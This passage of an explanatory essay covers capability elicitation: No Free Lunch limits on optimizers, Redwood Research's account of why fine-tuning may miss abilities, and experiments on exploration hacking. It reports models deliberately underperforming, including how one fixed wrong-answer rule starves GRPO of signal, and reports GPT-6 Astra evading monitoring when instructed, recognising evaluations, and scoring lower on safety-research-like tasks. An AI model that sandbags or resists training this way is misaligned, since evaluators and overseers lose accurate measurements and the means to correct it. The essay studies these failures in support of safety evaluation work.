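Choosing the optimizer with the best record on earlier systems assumes that the new system resembles them, which is uncertain when its architecture is unfamiliar. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares a scientist who chooses whichever learning method did best on data held back for testing with one who chooses whichever did worst. Across all possible problems, the two do equally well. Nearly everyone would still prefer the first scientist's approach, but that preference depends on assuming that new problems resemble old ones.

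The usual reply is that real problems are a small and unusual part of all possible ones. *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) points out that the theorem does not hold when only certain subsets of problems matter. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* derives the exact conditions that the theorem needs and concludes that they "can not be expected to be fulfilled". According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), there are no such theorems for functions of real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases. (This last point matters less in practice, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits.)

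Trained systems are not arbitrary functions. There are 2^(2^40), or about 2^(1.1 trillion), ways to label every 40-bit input as a success or a failure. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(112 billion) possible settings, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of these functions. Training narrows the range further, often to systems in which a small change to the input changes the score slightly, which is why black-box gradient estimates worked on image classifiers.

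Wolpert and Macready anticipated this reply. They argue that structure helps only when the searcher knows what it is and builds it into the method. Their theorem also holds for some highly structured sets of problems, such as the set produced by assigning one fixed list of scores to the inputs in every possible order. The 40-bit key is an example, with a list of one success and about 1.1 trillion failures. If all keys are equally likely, no method beats checking them one by one, even though a tiny network could implement the lock.

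The theorem therefore means that an optimizer is not guaranteed to work on any new system, though it still might. The searches on Go programs, image classifiers and protein predictors are good evidence that trained systems often have structure that an optimizer can use without words. They are weaker evidence about abilities that show no partial signs, because in most of these searches the score could improve gradually. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide some behaviours so well that nobody could feasibly find them by testing it.

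### Abilities that training may not bring out

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses when fine-tuning might fail to bring out an ability that a model has. Some of the reasons it gives don't involve the model trying to hide the ability.

A search that trains a model on people's demonstrations can miss an ability because the demonstrations may teach a worse method than the model's own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as people do. An agent trained to copy people might check less often and do worse. Redwood replies that people can put far more effort into an example than the model does, such as by spending a week on something an agent produces in five minutes. This would stop working for a system far better than people at the task.

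Another reason applies to models with a recurrent state, such as Mamba and RWKV. Such a model might learn from experience by changing its state while its weights stay fixed. Suppose developers train it on tasks lasting a few days, and its skill at learning happens to extend to tasks lasting a month. Improving that skill directly would require tracing each weight's effect through a month of state updates.

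Procedures of this kind often fail over long periods. At each step back, the calculation multiplies the training signal by some factor. Over a thousand steps, a factor of 0.99 reduces the signal to about 0.00004 of its original size, while a factor of 1.01 makes it about 21,000 times as large. Developers might therefore be unable to train the model to learn over a month, even though it can already do so. If the model then held back during tests, fine-tuning might not reveal the ability.

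Redwood presents this only as a possibility, and nobody appears to have tested it. It is most worrying for a system that holds back. With any other system, an evaluator could let it run for a month and see what it had learned, without training it at all. That would still be slow. An optimizer that had to see each result before planning the next test would get only twelve rounds a year, although it could test many copies in each round. Methods that only compare scores don't need to trace effects back through time, but they usually need many runs. (Recurrent-depth language models are a different case, because they finish their loops before producing each token.)

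### Targets that avoid trying

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, so an ability stays hidden if the target never tries the strategy that would show it. Researchers call it exploration hacking when the target deliberately avoids that strategy.

Redwood replies that evaluators can often get around it by telling the target which strategy to try and checking that it does so. They could also automate this by having one model suggest the strategies that a person might think of after long thought, and another check that the target carried them out competently. If performance still looked suspiciously poor, a person would write better actions for the target to learn from. But each of these steps requires someone to know what a good strategy looks like.

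In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could resist in this way. They trained Qwen3-14B to do badly on certain tasks, then tried to restore its performance with reinforcement learning. On one coding benchmark, a model that was only told to do badly recovered within 100 training steps, while a model trained to do badly stayed well below its normal level for more than 500 steps.

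Models that followed one fixed rule for giving poor answers resisted training better than models that varied their wrong answers, because GRPO, the training method, gets no signal from a group of answers with equal scores. Training was harder to resist on coding problems with several test cases than on multiple-choice questions, because different attempts passed different tests and the training could build on those differences. Partial credit helped here for the same reason it helps with the 40-bit key.

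Fine-tuning on good examples doesn't rely on the target to explore, and it quickly restored the hidden abilities. On another coding benchmark, a strongly locked model recovered after about 100 steps of training on good solutions from a smaller model. This supports Redwood's suggestion of supplying better actions, at least when good actions are available. Jang and colleagues tested only one family of models and one reinforcement learning method, and a stronger method might have succeeded without examples.

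They also tested leading models that nobody had trained to resist. When told only that they were in training, the models rarely held back to avoid being changed. When also given a reason and a strategy for doing so, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to about 58 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. In another test, 12 models could learn about their supposed training by reading files. Even when the files contained the least information, an AI judge classed 17.9% of responses as exploration hacking.

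Redwood's post argued that models of its time probably could not do targeted sandbagging, but that is out of date. When OpenAI's researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could do badly on evaluations without being caught, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Astra also often recognises evaluations. The newsletter Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which had early access, concluded that this made its own tests less useful.

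A model can also underperform without any such instruction. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when a coding task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, the paired tasks used technically identical code with different names and comments. The gap fell to 0.75 points when the researchers excluded every run where the model's reasoning expressed an ethical doubt. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI researcher who says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. The model may have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse openly.

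The optimizer, like the target, might hold back. Looking for dangerous abilities is safety research, so a model like Astra might put little effort into the search and report that it found nothing. Nobody appears to have measured this in elicitation work. An evaluator could check for it by giving the optimizer a target with a planted ability, described in the same way as the real target.

Redwood also describes why it is difficult for a model to hide an ability. Deliberately doing badly on only a few tasks produces suspiciously uneven results, but doing badly on many makes ordinary training more likely to remove the habit. This difficulty protects evaluators less when they can't predict what a system should be good at, and they would know least about a new kind of system.

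Deliberate avoidance requires a target that understands it is in training and can plan around that. A Go program or a protein predictor almost certainly can't do this, so the argument mainly concerns systems that reason. But any target that responds the same way every time can block reinforcement learning by accident. Adding randomness to the target's actions fixes this, including in systems that don't use language.

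### Abilities that nobody has seen

Tests on planted abilities can check an elicitation method only up to a level that researchers have already observed, because the recovery formula needs the model's open score and there is no such score for an ability that nobody has seen. Redwood gives the example of a recurrent model that hides how well it can learn. Researchers could not build a test around its full learning ability because they would never have seen it.

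Redwood points out that planted abilities also share something that natural ones may lack, since developers designed all of these models to underperform. It proposes planting abilities in many different ways. It also argues that fine-tuning should remove underperformance whatever the mechanism, because "do your best" is a simple change that a model can learn from a few examples. If varied tests confirmed this, evaluators would have more reason to trust the method on cases they can't check.

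So far, fine-tuning has unlocked models with several kinds of lock, as expected from Redwood's argument, but when examples were scarce it worked better on some locks than on others. The argument is also less useful for an ability that is unknown only because nobody has found the right input.
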